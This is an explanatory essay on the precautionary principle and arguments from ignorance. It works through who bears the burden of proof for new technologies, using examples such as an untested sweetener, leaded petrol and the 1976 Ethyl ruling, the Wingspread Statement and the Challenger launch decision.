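# Unproven Danger, Unproven Safety and the Precautionary Principle

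## Four conclusions people draw from a lack of proof

The precautionary principle is a family of rules in environmental law, public health and technology policy about what to do when a product or activity might cause serious harm and nobody has yet shown whether it does. Governments and campaigners have worded these rules very differently, from the cautious phrasing of the Rio Declaration of 1992 to the more demanding Wingspread Statement of 1998. In most disputes over the rules, both sides agree that proof is lacking. Some people conclude that a technology is safe because nobody has proved it dangerous, while others conclude that it is a cause for worry because nobody has proved it safe.

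Take a new sweetener. A company has made it in a laboratory, no population has a history of eating it, and nobody has run a long study in animals or in people. So nobody has proved it harmful, and nobody has proved it harmless. At least four conclusions are on offer:

1. Nobody has proved the sweetener dangerous, so it is safe.
2. Nobody has proved the sweetener safe, so it is dangerous.
3. Nobody has proved the sweetener dangerous, so there is no need for precaution.
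4. Nobody has proved the sweetener safe, so there is a need for precaution.

"It is safe" and "it is dangerous" are claims about the sweetener, and they are true or false whatever anyone does. The conclusions about precaution concern what a regulator, a shop or a parent ought to do. People move from one kind to the other without noticing. Andone and Lomelí Hernández (2022), in *On Arguments from Ignorance in Policy-Making*, describe a case from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when researchers had found no evidence that the coronavirus transmitted to children up to the age of 12. Policy-makers in the Netherlands and Denmark, among other countries, concluded that children could safely play together outdoors and return to their classrooms. Their reasoning took two steps, from "no evidence" to "safe" and from "safe" to "open the schools". Some critics objected to the first step because there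 might be no evidence only because few people had looked.

### The argument from ignorance

An argument from ignorance concludes that a claim is false because nobody has proved it, or true because nobody has disproved it. "Nobody has proved the sweetener dangerous, so it is safe" has this form, and so does "nobody has proved the sweetener safe, so it is dangerous". Both premises are true of the untested sweetener, but the conclusions cannot both be true, so the form alone is not a reliable guide to whether a conclusion is true. *Conceptualizing fallacies* (2002) makes the same point with two arguments about God, one concluding that God exists because nobody has proved that God does not, and the other concluding that God does not exist because nobody has proved that God does.

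Tuzet (2015) gives a real example, the inference from "no scientific proof that silicone breast implants are unsafe" to "they are safe". Fallacy Files' *Appeal to Ignorance* has another from Senator Joseph McCarthy, who brought the US Senate a list of supposed Communists in the State Department. He admitted having little information about one man on the list beyond an agency's statement that nothing in the files disproved the man's Communist connections.

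The name comes from John Locke, who in 1690 listed four ways in which people press others to agree with them. One, which he called *argumentum ad ignorantiam*, was to demand that an opponent either accept the proof on offer or produce a better one. Locke objected that this doesn't establish whether the claim is true, because an opponent might be too ignorant to offer a better proof even if the claim is wrong. Later writers used the label instead for inferring that a claim is false because it is unproved. The two are similar because in both, one side makes the other do the proving.

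Anyone who argues "not dangerous, therefore safe" also has to define both words first. Ruling out one claim supports another only if one of the two must be true. "It is raining" and "it is sunny" are both false on a cloudy day, as Andone and Lomelí Hernández point out, and a product that nobody has proved unhealthy may be neither healthy nor unhealthy. The testers may also have looked for the wrong thing, such as toxic ingredients in a product full of sugar and fat. The sweetener might be harmless at one spoonful a day and harmful at ten, or harmless to everyone except people with a rare disorder.

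### When the argument is reasonable

Textbooks usually list the argument from ignorance as a fallacy. In *Arguments from Ignorance*, the philosopher Douglas Walton argues that it is also a common and legitimate way to reason. His examples fall into two groups.

In one group of cases, people conclude that something is not so because a proper search found no evidence of it. Walton (1988), in *Burden of Proof*, imagines a thorough FBI investigation that finds no evidence that a man called Bob is a Soviet spy. The investigators may reasonably conclude that he is not one, so long as they hold the conclusion tentatively. Walton (2008), in *Presumption, Burden of Proof and Lack of Evidence*, gives a historical example. Historians have searched tombstones, accounts of military campaigns and other sources without finding a single Roman soldier decorated after his death, and they infer that the Romans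 did not give posthumous decorations. The inference is good, though a single counterexample would overturn it.

These arguments rely on a premise that people tend to leave out, namely that if the thing were so, the search would have found it. *Conceptualizing fallacies* points out that adding this premise makes the argument an ordinary valid one. Walton's example there is the fungicide quintozene. He thinks it is reasonable to argue that "nobody has proved quintozene harmful to humans, so it is not", because researchers have tested it. A failed search is stronger evidence the more likely it was to succeed, and probability theory can make this exact. Nobody has searched for harm from the untested sweetener, so the missing premise is false and the lack of proof does not support "it is safe".

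The conclusion "it is dangerous" would need a different premise, that somebody would have proved the sweetener safe by now if it were. This premise is plainly false for a substance nobody has studied. It could be somewhat plausible in an unusual case, for example if the company had run ten trials designed to show safety and could not point to one that did.

Walton's other group rests on a presumption, a proposition that people accept without proof until somebody gives a reason to drop it. For example, if Larry picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded, he is wise to handle it as though it were, even though he has no evidence that it is. Similarly, a criminal court finds a defendant not guilty if the prosecution fails to prove guilt, even if the defence has called no witnesses.

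The line between the groups can be thin, and Walton illustrates it with two missing people. One vanished from an ordinary life in a city, and the law declares him dead after a fixed number of years. This is a presumption, because he could easily have survived. The other went missing in cold mountains where nobody has ever lasted a week. In that case, the absence of any sign of life is itself evidence of death, which Walton calls negative evidence. Regulators who treat a sweetener as harmless for lack of complaints may be relying on either a presumption or negative evidence, and the difference matters a great deal.

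Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, who study argument as a discussion with rules, do not accept this account and hold that every genuine argument from ignorance is a fallacy. They think an acquittal is no exception, because the court concludes only that nobody has proved guilt, not that the defendant is innocent. *Conceptualizing fallacies* describes the disagreement over particular cases as mostly one of terminology, which seems right. The stricter wording is still useful for sweeteners, because a regulator can report that nobody has shown harm without claiming that the product is safe. Hinton (2018), in *On Arguments from Ignorance*, objects instead that Walton's elaborations of the argument's form are unnecessary and unhelpful.

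### Proof, and evidence that is good enough

People in these disputes confuse two meanings of "proof." In logic and mathematics, a proof shows that a conclusion must be true if its premises are true. No one can prove in this sense that a sweetener is safe, however many people have eaten it without harm, because the next person might fall ill. In everyday and legal speech, proving something means giving enough evidence to meet some standard.

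Under the food-additive rules in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, a substance is safe when competent scientists have "a reasonable certainty" that it is not harmful under the intended conditions of use. The same passage states that nobody can establish absolute harmlessness with complete certainty.

A speaker can exploit the double meaning of "proof" to suggest a danger or to deny one. If proof means certainty, "nobody has proved it safe" is true even of bread. A manufacturer who wants to deny a danger can keep calling for more studies, since no study can establish harm beyond all doubt.

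### Who must prove what, and how well

The burden of proof is the duty to supply evidence, and the side that bears it loses if the evidence falls short. The standard of proof is how much evidence is enough to meet that duty. Walton combines the two in one definition, an allocation that sets how strong an argument one side needs to persuade the other. It helps to keep them separate for questions of safety.

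In Walton's dry-cleaning case, a customer seeks compensation for the loss of a dress she says she left at the cleaner's. She has no receipt, and the cleaner's books contain no record of the dress. The judge finds for the cleaner because the customer had to prove that she had handed the dress over. If she had argued instead that the cleaner could not prove she had *not* delivered it, Walton says, her argument would have been fallacious. Both sides rely on a gap in the other's evidence, and the rule about who must prove delivery determines which gap counts.

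Standards vary with the setting. An American criminal court wants proof beyond reasonable doubt, while many civil claims need only evidence that tips the balance. Burdens also come in several kinds, and Walton reports a division by Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor, who build formal models of legal argument:

- The burden of persuasion rests on one party for the whole trial. In a Dutch manslaughter case the prosecution must prove that the defendant killed, and did so with intent.
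- The evidential burden is lighter. A defendant who pleads self-defence need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, such as a witness who saw the victim threaten him with a knife.
- The tactical burden moves back and forth as each side answers the other's latest evidence.

For the sweetener, then, "the company bears the burden" only partly describes a policy. A regulator might make the company prove safety from the start, or it might leave the sweetener alone until a critic produces some evidence of harm, such as a few worrying results in rats, and only then ask the company to respond. The standard of proof matters as much. A company that must prove safety, but can do it with one short study, may have an easier time than a company whose product a critic can stop with a single case report.

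A real sweetener, the sugar D-allulose, has been through a procedure of this kind. The European Commission wanted a safety opinion on it, and the expert panel of the European Food Safety Authority found gaps in the data, including data on damage to genes and on effects in humans. The panel asked the applicant to fill these gaps, but the applicant never replied, despite several reminders. In *Safety of D-allulose as a novel food pursuant to Regulation (EU) 2015/2283* (2025), the panel concluded that the sweetener's safety "cannot be established". It did not conclude that D-allulose is dangerous, and the applicant's failure to reply would not have been evidence for that.

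### From ignorance to action

Neither conclusion about precaution follows from the lack of proof alone. Andone and Lomelí Hernández argue that policy-makers who reason from ignorance also need what they call an overriding reason to act, because uncertainty alone can equally be a reason to do nothing. In the pandemic, they find such a reason in the risk that inaction also posed to people's health. The same holds less strongly for the sweetener, since leaving it on the shelves is as much a decision as taking it off.

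The missing premise can be a rule about who has the burden of proof. If anyone who wants to restrict a product must first prove that it does harm, then nobody may restrict the sweetener yet. Under a different rule, the seller of a new product must first prove that it is safe, so the company must wait. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about the sweetener, including how little anyone knows, and still disagree about whether to sell it.

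The premise can also concern the consequences of a wrong decision. Walton describes a pilot who asked passengers to fasten their seat belts again, although he told them there was no evidence of further turbulence. An unnecessary request would cause them a small inconvenience, whereas wrongly keeping quiet might have led to injuries. Walton suggests that weighing consequences and probabilities might have favoured silence, because turbulence was so unlikely, but that a burden of proof still shifts the decision towards safety. A premise about consequences and a premise about burdens of proof can therefore support different decisions, and somebody who prefers the calculation will want to know why the burden of proof should favour safety.

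People can also disagree about whose losses to count. *Conceptualizing fallacies* notes that when Walton condemns McCarthy's reasoning, he weighs the harm to the accused but leaves out the harm that actual Communists in government might have done. The sweetener might make some people ill, but keeping it off the market could hurt the company and perhaps diabetics who would be better off with it than with sugar.

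Comparing consequences also requires some idea of how likely they are. Decision theorists distinguish risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. In ordinary speech "risk" covers both, which causes confusion. If good studies showed that the sweetener makes one eater in 10,000 ill, a million eaters would mean about 100 illnesses, a number that a regulator can set against the benefits. Before anybody has tested the sweetener, the figure for a million eaters might be zero or 50,000, and there is no record of past cases to show which is more likely. Andone and Lomelí Hernández see the same difficulty in any novel situation, since the repeated events that give probabilities their strength have not yet happened. A regulator facing the untested sweetener can calculate with a best guess, pay for studies and wait, or fall back on a rule about who has to prove what.

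## The view that restrictions need demonstrated danger

The demonstrated-danger view is that an activity may go ahead unrestricted until evidence shows that it does harm. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist who wrote about science policy, recalled in *The Burden of Proof* that technology had long been treated as "innocent until proved guilty", and people accepted a new product if it survived in the market and nobody had convincingly shown that it did harm. Brooks thought the burden was shifting to innovators by the time he wrote, and even the makers of cars, pesticides and detergents were having to show that their products were harmless. The older norm still has defenders and has resurfaced in calls for evidence-based AI policy.

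### Why the accuser should supply the proof

One argument for the view comes from logic. A single well-documented poisoning can show that a sweetener does harm, but no number of healthy eaters can prove it harmless. So it seems fair to ask the critic to prove harm and unfair to ask the seller to prove safety, since the seller never could.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a practical argument for this view in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to *American Scientist* written days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Trying to prove that no harm will occur is extremely expensive, he argued, because somebody has to rule out one hypothetical danger after another. The Hudson Institute's *Technological Innovation* goes further and reports no experience of an advance study good enough to justify the conclusion that an innovation held no excessive danger.

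This argument works well against anyone who demands certainty, but less well against a standard that a seller can meet, such as the "reasonable certainty" of the US food-additive rules. Harm can also be hard to show from one case. If the sweetener gives one in 10,000 people who eat it a common illness, no single patient's case can show that it was the cause, so the critic needs a large study just as the seller does.

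Another argument is based on the freedom to innovate. The philosopher Max More wrote *The Proactionary Principle* as an alternative to the precautionary principle, following an online summit in 2004. He holds that this freedom is valuable to humanity, so the burden of proof falls on whoever proposes a restriction. He contrasts precaution with the common law, which makes people pay for injuries they cause, in proportion to how foreseeable the risk was. He compares a precautionary ban to an injunction that no court has granted, and says nobody is held accountable for the damage it does. Wildavsky similarly called the demand for guarantees against error a "Kangaroo Court" that declares modern technology guilty as charged.

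The people who make a sweetener or want to eat it have an interest in not being stopped on mere suspicion. That interest is enough to support the defender's comparison with a criminal trial, even though the sweetener itself has no right to a fair one. The comparison is weaker when it comes to investigation, because a prosecutor has police, powers of search and a public budget, while someone who suspects a chemical is dangerous may have none of these.

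Wildavsky's main argument, made in *Searching for Safety* (1988), was that resilience is usually a better safety strategy than anticipation. *Anticipation* means predicting a harm and preventing it. *Resilience* means building the capacity to recover from harms after they appear, and to learn from them. Wildavsky and Wildavsky explain in *Risk and Safety* that anticipation requires knowing what the harm will be, how probable it is, and what remedy would work without making things worse. People rarely know all this about new technologies. Resilience instead requires wealth, knowledge and organisation, which are useful against harms that nobody foresaw.

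On this account, a society that stops experimenting also stops getting safer. First models are seldom reliable, and later ones improve because people use the first and find its faults. Wildavsky thought the steam engine would never have survived a demand for proof of safety. Restrictions that slow economic growth also harm health. The Wildavskys cite an estimate by Peter Huber that a 15 per cent rise in income reduces a 45-year-old manufacturing worker's risk about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace.

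Mistaken restrictions also deprive people of benefits. In 1969 the US Food and Drug Administration banned cyclamates, a common group of artificial sweeteners, after rats on heavy doses developed bladder cancer. According to the Hudson Institute, the researchers had tested cyclamates in combination with other chemicals, and later studies failed to confirm the result. The ban cost the food and drink industries an estimated $120 million and may have deprived people with diabetes of a useful product. The institute also suggests that aspirin might not be approved if a company submitted it as a new drug, since it can cause stomach bleeding. More argues that regulators should count such losses every time they consider a restriction.

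More's position is milder than it first looks, because he would consider restrictions when a possible harm has "both significant probability and severity", even if nobody has suffered it yet. He also gives known threats priority over hypothetical ones, which are unlimited in number. The makers of leaded petrol spent half a century defending a stricter version of the demonstrated-danger view, which requires proof of actual harm.

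### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s, Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors found that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped "knock", the uneven burning that limited an engine's power. The new fuel went on sale in February 1923, although doctors already knew that lead was an industrial poison.

*A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) reconstructs what officials and companies told each other beforehand. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger near the ground on busy streets. One official there wanted experiments, but the director of the division that would have run them refused, because they might take a year and ordinary use of the fuel would show whether there was a risk. This was trial and error with the public as the subjects. When Surgeon General Hugh Cumming asked DuPont, which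 was to manufacture the additive, about the risk, Midgley replied that they had given it serious thought but had collected "no actual experimental data". He was still confident that the average street would contain no detectable lead.

General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to study the dangers. The first agreement, in September 1923, left the Bureau fairly free to report its final conclusions. By June 1924 the company had won the right to comment on manuscripts before publication. Two months later the Ethyl Corporation, a new company that would sell the additive, asked for the right to approve them as well, and the Bureau agreed.

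That October, five of the 49 workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died of lead poisoning and 35 others fell severely ill. New York City and many other places banned the fuel. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau released preliminary findings that the danger to the public was remote. Cecil Drinker, a professor of public health at Harvard, told the Bureau that its report was inadequate. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, objected to the source of the funding and thought the experimental conditions were unsuited to the real question.

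An unsigned editorial in the *American Journal of Public Health* nevertheless referred to "complete safety". Rosner (2026) recounts that its author, Emery Hayhurst, sat on the journal's editorial committee and was an undisclosed consultant to the manufacturers. Rosner testifies for plaintiffs in lawsuits over lead, so he is not neutral. But the journal's editors checked their archive in 1985 and published what amounted to an apology.

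#### The 1925 conference

The makers suspended distribution of the fuel on 5 May 1925, and on 20 May Cumming convened a conference of industry, labour and public health experts. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) quotes the proceedings at length. Robert Kehoe, a physician whom General Motors had hired the year before, promised that distribution would stop at once if anyone could show "an actual hazard" from handling the fuel or from its exhaust. But he argued that nobody should throw away so useful a material "on the basis of opinion". Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl and its owners, agreed that only proof, not fear, could justify stopping.

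A New York hospital director named Touart proposed instead that the fuel be kept from the public until someone had conclusively shown that it was *not* poisonous. His proposal failed. The public health experts had little evidence, and most of the data at the conference came from the companies or from research they had sponsored at the Bureau of Mines.

The critics won one concession, a further investigation paid for entirely from public funds. In their *Report of Committee of Seven Recognized Authorities*, dated 17 January 1926, the seven experts Cumming appointed found "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, provided it was properly regulated. They also warned that wider use might create conditions unlike those they had studied, and that even the slight storage of lead they had observed might eventually cause chronic disease. They therefore wrote that the investigation must not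 lapse.

It stopped being a public project almost at once, when the Public Health Service took Kehoe's advice that the industry should pay for any further studies. Sales resumed in June 1926. Nriagu adds that the outcome was widely reported as a finding that the fuel was safe. The committee had said only that the evidence did not justify a ban.

#### Kehoe's laboratory and Patterson's measurements

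For the next four decades, most of the American research on lead came from Kehoe's laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. The lead industry built and equipped it, financed most of the research, and paid all but one dollar a year of Kehoe's salary. Kehoe described the laboratory as the only source of new information on health standards for lead. His studies supported the claims that some lead in the body was natural, that people usually excreted as much as they took in, and that lead caused no poisoning below a threshold. For young children, he put this threshold at 80 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood.

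Kehoe had treated the amount of lead in typical Americans as normal, but in 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson disputed that it was natural. Patterson estimated how much lead people would have carried before industry and concluded that typical Americans had at least 100 times as much. He put the lead in pre-industrial air at 0.0005 micrograms per cubic metre, compared with more than 1 microgram in the cities of his day, about 2,000 times as much. If everyone had absorbed so much lead, comparing one group of Americans with another might reveal little about its effects. In 1966 Patterson told a Senate subcommittee that public health agencies were violating their duties by investigating lead jointly with the industry.

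Nriagu plainly admires Patterson and gives him much of the credit for ending Kehoe's dominance. Patterson suspected that ordinary exposure had effects that doctors might find difficult or impossible to detect, but his measurements did not prove that it made people ill. They did remove one reason to be reassured by the earlier lack of evidence of harm, because a study that uses contaminated people as its baseline can easily miss the harm.

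The industry was still making much the same case in 1975, when one of its defenders, J. F. Cole, wrote that nobody can be absolutely certain that a substance is safe, and that ignorance about lead was a reason for more research but not for "stringent restrictions". By then American motorists were burning more than 270,000 tons of lead a year.

#### The ruling of 1976

The 1970 amendments to the Clean Air Act allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to restrict a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973 the agency ordered refiners to reduce the lead in gasoline in stages over five years, to an average of half a gram per gallon. Ethyl and other companies sued, arguing that the law required proof of actual harm. In December 1974 a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington set the rules aside.

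In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the full D.C. Circuit reheard the case and upheld the rules by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote for the majority that to endanger means to threaten, so a hurricane can endanger a town even if it leaves the town untouched. He also rejected Ethyl's fallback argument that harm must at least be probable, because danger depends on both probability and severity, and a smaller chance of a worse harm can be enough. The agency could not act on "hunches or wild guesses", but it could draw on suspected relationships, trends and projections from imperfect data.

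Wright also explained why proof of harm was so hard to obtain:

- The effects might appear only after a lifetime of exposure, and emissions had been at current levels for 20 years at most.
- Everyone breathed lead, so researchers could not find an unexposed group for comparison.
- People also took in lead from food, paint and dust, which made it hard to isolate the effect of petrol.
- Researchers could not ethically give people large doses to speed things up.

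Ethyl wanted the agency to show that lead from petrol was dangerous "in and of itself". Wright replied with an example in which air alone would give a person 30 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood, and food another 30. Neither amount would be dangerous alone, but the total of 60 would be a definite threat to health. If regulators had to prove that each source was dangerous by itself, they could hardly ever act against any of them.

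The ruling settled what one statute allowed and did not decide which rule is best in general. Courts defer to agencies in such cases, so the judges asked only whether the EPA's decision had a rational basis. The same Act contains a version of the demonstrated-danger rule. The EPA had to find an actual "adverse effect" before it could list a pollutant for national air quality standards. Wright thought this stricter test reasonable because a listing forces every state to take costly action.

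#### A reason not to look

The demonstrated-danger view depends on a good search for evidence, but a rule that allows a product to be sold until someone finds harm gives the seller a reason not to look, because a discovery could end sales. Brooks (1970) argued more generally in *The Assessment of Technology* that the people who decide on a technology often have little incentive, responsibility or authority to consider its undesirable consequences.

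Kehoe's promise to stop as soon as somebody showed a hazard therefore carried little risk for Ethyl. Nriagu cites the historian Alan Loeb's observation that the company did well either way. If leaded petrol turned out to be harmless, Ethyl had been right to sell it, and if it was harmful, proof would take a long time and the public would bear the harm meanwhile. This can happen without anyone falsifying a result, as long as the people with money for research choose the questions and nobody else can afford to study different ones.

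### Keeping the rule and funding the research

A defender can reply that the research was at fault, not the rule. The 1926 committee had asked for continuing study, and the government let the industry take it over. Independent researchers with public money might have done Patterson's work decades earlier, and Kehoe's own standard would then have supported restricting the fuel. The defender would therefore fund such research and still require evidence of harm before restricting anything.

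The National Research Council's *Technology* (1969) gives this reply some support. It called for basic research well before a technology spreads, and for monitoring systems that could detect small changes early. According to the report, people would probably have noticed the build-up of the pesticide DDT sooner with better monitoring. It recommended that researchers anticipate the worst more often, without slowing development. It also warned that intervening very early could close off options worth far more than the harm it prevented.

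The defender can also point to what replaced lead. Refiners turned to the additive MTBE, which reduced smog but, by the end of the 1990s, had leaked from tens of thousands of underground tanks and polluted groundwater. Wildavsky had warned, according to Contemporary Thinkers' summary, that bans on familiar chemicals could bring in substitutes that people knew much less about. Yet McGarity (2004), in *MTBE*, attributes the crisis to regulatory failure and identifies five points at which the EPA or Congress could have prevented or greatly reduced it. It is also easy to exaggerate what a ban on lead in 1925 would have sacrificed. Kovarik (1994), in *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*, argues that General Motors chose lead over other viable alternatives. The loss would have been lead's advantage over the next best option, not the whole benefit of better engines.

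Independent funding doesn't solve the problem of delay. The committee of 1926 was publicly funded, and it still found no grounds for a ban after a few months' work. Even honest members could not observe in that time what lead does over decades. Under the demonstrated-danger view, the fuel stays on sale while the long studies run. Americans burned more than six million tons of lead in petrol between 1926 and 1985, by Nriagu's estimate, and few of the people who breathed it had chosen to.

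Compensating people after they were harmed, as in More's common-law model, would have helped little. Lead from petrol is indistinguishable in the blood from lead from food or paint, so a sick child's parents would have struggled to show whose lead was responsible.

Irreversible harm is an even harder problem for this view, because trial and error only works if people survive the error and can correct it. Wildavsky accepted this. Wildavsky and Weiner wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978) that if the slightest error could cause a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from. In his 1979 letter, Wildavsky wanted a balance between the two strategies, with advance protection against only the most likely or most dangerous evils. Max More also gives irreversible impacts priority over temporary ones.

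These concessions are large, because acting on them means judging which activities could do irreversible damage before any of them has done it. That judgement can only rest on theory, analogy and incomplete data, much like the evidence the EPA used against lead. A defender can still insist that this evidence be good, but that sets a standard of proof and gives up the requirement that harm occur before any restriction.

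## The view that a new technology must first be shown to be safe

Touart's failed proposal at the 1925 conference on leaded petrol is an example of strong precaution, the position that whoever introduces a possible danger must first show that it is acceptably safe. Unlike the demonstrated-danger view, strong precaution does not allow a technology to be sold while its safety is unknown. Ethyl sold its fuel through decades of study, but Touart's rule would have required the studies before any sales.

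A company that must show that a product is safe before selling it has a good reason to pay for research. It also has a reason to prefer favorable results, so someone independent still needs to check them, even under strong precaution.

### The Wingspread Statement

The best-known text for this position is the *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle*. It came out of a three-day meeting in January 1998 at Wingspread, the Johnson Foundation's headquarters in Racine, Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network convened the meeting of about 35 people, including scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists, and published the statement. The statement calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if scientists have not fully established some cause-and-effect relationships. It places the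 burden of proof on the proponent of the activity, "rather than the public".

The signatories also wanted an open and democratic process that includes the people who might be harmed, and an examination of every alternative, including doing nothing. In 1925, the second demand would have required regulators to consider the other anti-knock options that Kovarik thinks General Motors passed over, as well as the toxicity of lead.

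Their reasons were mostly historical. They listed asthma, birth defects, species extinctions, ozone depletion and other damage, and blamed regulation based on risk assessment for failing to prevent it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives asbestos as a typical case, in which regulators disregarded the danger for lack of proof and often learned of the link to lung disease too late. A list of past disasters is good evidence that regulators have let harmful things through, but it can't show how often they have stopped harmless ones, which is the mistake Wildavsky worried about.

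Another argument is that it is fairer to put the burden on proponents. SEHN's *The Precautionary Principle* (1998) describes the alternative as putting it on "victims or potential victims". The people who breathed lead from petrol did not profit from it and could not have paid for a laboratory like Kehoe's.

The Wingspread wording is more demanding than the Rio Declaration's, but it sets neither a minimum level of harm nor a standard of proof for the proponent to meet. Even a threat of mild rashes would count. Ignorance of an activity's effects is not enough, however, because the activity has to raise a threat. In IATP's *The Precautionary Principle*, a newsletter account of the meeting, one participant said the idea starts from a "reasonable suspicion" that something bad might happen. On that reading, an untested sweetener would need precaution if its molecule resembled a known poison, but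 perhaps not if it were merely new.

The Sierra Club's *We support the precautionary principle* (2001) gives a stricter version, in which the proponent must prove the "harmlessness" of any activity that potentially threatens health or the environment. Taken literally, this requires certainty, so a workable form of strong precaution must require less.

### What the law accepts as showing safety

Several laws put the burden of proof on the seller and set a standard that a seller can meet. In the United States, for example, a 1938 law required companies to send safety evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug, but they could go ahead if the agency raised no objection in time. Congress tightened the law in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States. Since then, companies have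 had to wait for the FDA to approve a drug and to supply "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that it works.

The FDA judges a drug for the uses on its proposed label, which specifies the illness, dose and group of patients. It can approve a cancer drug that causes vomiting and hair loss, but would reject a headache pill with the same effects. An approved drug still carries some risk. A trial of 3,000 people will probably miss a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000, so the FDA keeps collecting reports after a drug is on sale and can withdraw its approval.

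The European Union's chemicals regulation, REACH, came into force in 2007 with the slogan "no data, no market". Companies must register a substance with the European Chemicals Agency if they make or import at least one tonne of it a year, and they must submit more data as the tonnage rises. Registration is a weaker requirement than drug approval because no official has to certify that the substance is safe before the company sells it.

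REACH is stricter about certain substances of very high concern, such as some that cause cancer. Once the EU has put one of these on its authorisation list, a company needs permission for each use. To get it, the company must show that it adequately controls the risks or, for some substances, that the benefits to society outweigh the risks and no suitable alternative exists. But when the authorities want to restrict a chemical outside this procedure, the burden of proof shifts to them, and they must show that its risk is unacceptable.

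Sellers can meet this kind of burden of proof, since drug companies win approvals every year by supplying evidence that meets a set standard for a specific use. More's complaint about lost benefits still applies, because patients have to wait for good drugs as well as bad ones.

### The Challenger launch decision

People can also reverse a burden of proof without noticing. NASA already had a strongly precautionary procedure for its Space Shuttle. Before each flight, contractors had to certify in writing that the parts they were responsible for were ready, and higher-level managers then reviewed the certificates. The shuttle *Challenger* nevertheless broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, chaired by William Rogers, took testimony about the night before the launch.

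Morton Thiokol made the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters. Rubber rings called O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of each booster, and the company's engineers feared that cold rubber would seal too slowly. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, compared using cold rubber to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and on that flight hot gas had leaked past the seals and left soot that Boisjoly called "jet black".

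In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F. NASA's managers questioned the evidence. Someone pointed out that gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F (24°C), so cold might not be the cause. Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had shown far more soot, but he couldn't quantify his concern when asked. He and a colleague had been trying since October to get data on the rubber's resilience. George Hardy, a deputy director at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

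Thiokol's side then asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, told the group it had to make a management decision. He asked Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. When the teleconference resumed, Thiokol's managers said that the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and they recommended launching.

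Boisjoly told the commission that a colleague had summed up the meeting best by saying that the engineers had "to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe", the reverse of the usual position in a readiness review. Lund similarly testified that his company had always had to defend its claim to be ready, but that evening "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work". He realised only several days later that the roles had switched.

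Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that the engineers could never have supplied such a proof. If they had proved that all the seals would fail, they would have been wrong, because five of them held.

NASA's managers gave a different account. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, denied telling Thiokol to reconsider. He testified that the launch rules set no temperature limit for the joints, that the shuttle had flown successfully 24 times under those rules, and that the engineers were proposing a new limit on the eve of a launch. He also cited two tests in which an O-ring had sealed at 30°F (−1°C), though not in an actual joint. Hardy thought that everyone had been free to speak and that the discussion was like many held before earlier flights.

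Mulloy could see the engineers as proposing a new restriction, for which he wanted a reason, while they could see him as proposing a flight in colder conditions than anyone had tried. A rule that puts the burden of proof on the proponent does not help until people agree on who the proponent is. The engineers had the better claim, because the readiness procedure required them to certify that the boosters would work in the conditions of that particular flight.

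The witnesses were testifying after a disaster, with their reputations at stake, and the reversal was only part of what went wrong. The commission also found that the officials who made the final decision did not know the engineers were still opposed, and very probably would not have launched had they known all the facts. The standard of proof also mattered. The engineers had found soot on the seals and had a plausible explanation for it, which might have been enough to stop the launch if their listeners had asked for good evidence of danger rather than certainty.

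### Jonas and the pessimistic forecast

After the accident, NASA redesigned the joint and flew the shuttle again. Hans Jonas, a German-born American philosopher, was concerned with failures that might leave nobody able to correct them.

*Technology and Responsibility* (Jonas, 1972) describes an older ethics in which people judged actions by their near effects and left the distant ones to chance or providence. That was reasonable while human power was small. A chorus in Sophocles' *Antigone* praises man for crossing the sea and ploughing the soil, but the Earth he ploughs is "deathless" and "unwearied", and nothing he does can really damage it. Modern technology can damage the Earth, and its effects are often irreversible. They also accumulate, so each generation acts in a situation its predecessors never faced, "for which the lessons of experience are powerless".

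If that is right, it is a serious problem for Wildavsky's trust in trial and error, which depends on experience being a useful guide to the next trial. Jonas also thought that people's ability to predict consequences would always lag behind their ability to cause them. He therefore held that they had a duty to learn as much as they could and to recognise how much they did not know.

Hans Jonas turned this into a rule in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979. Bertrand Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, explains that Jonas recommended a "heuristics of fear", by which people should listen to the forecast of catastrophe when forecasts differ and the survival of genuine human life is at stake. The case for doing so is strongest when one mistake would be much worse than the other. People who wrongly heed the pessimist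 give up or postpone an improvement, but if they wrongly heed the optimist, they may lose everything, including the chance to recover.

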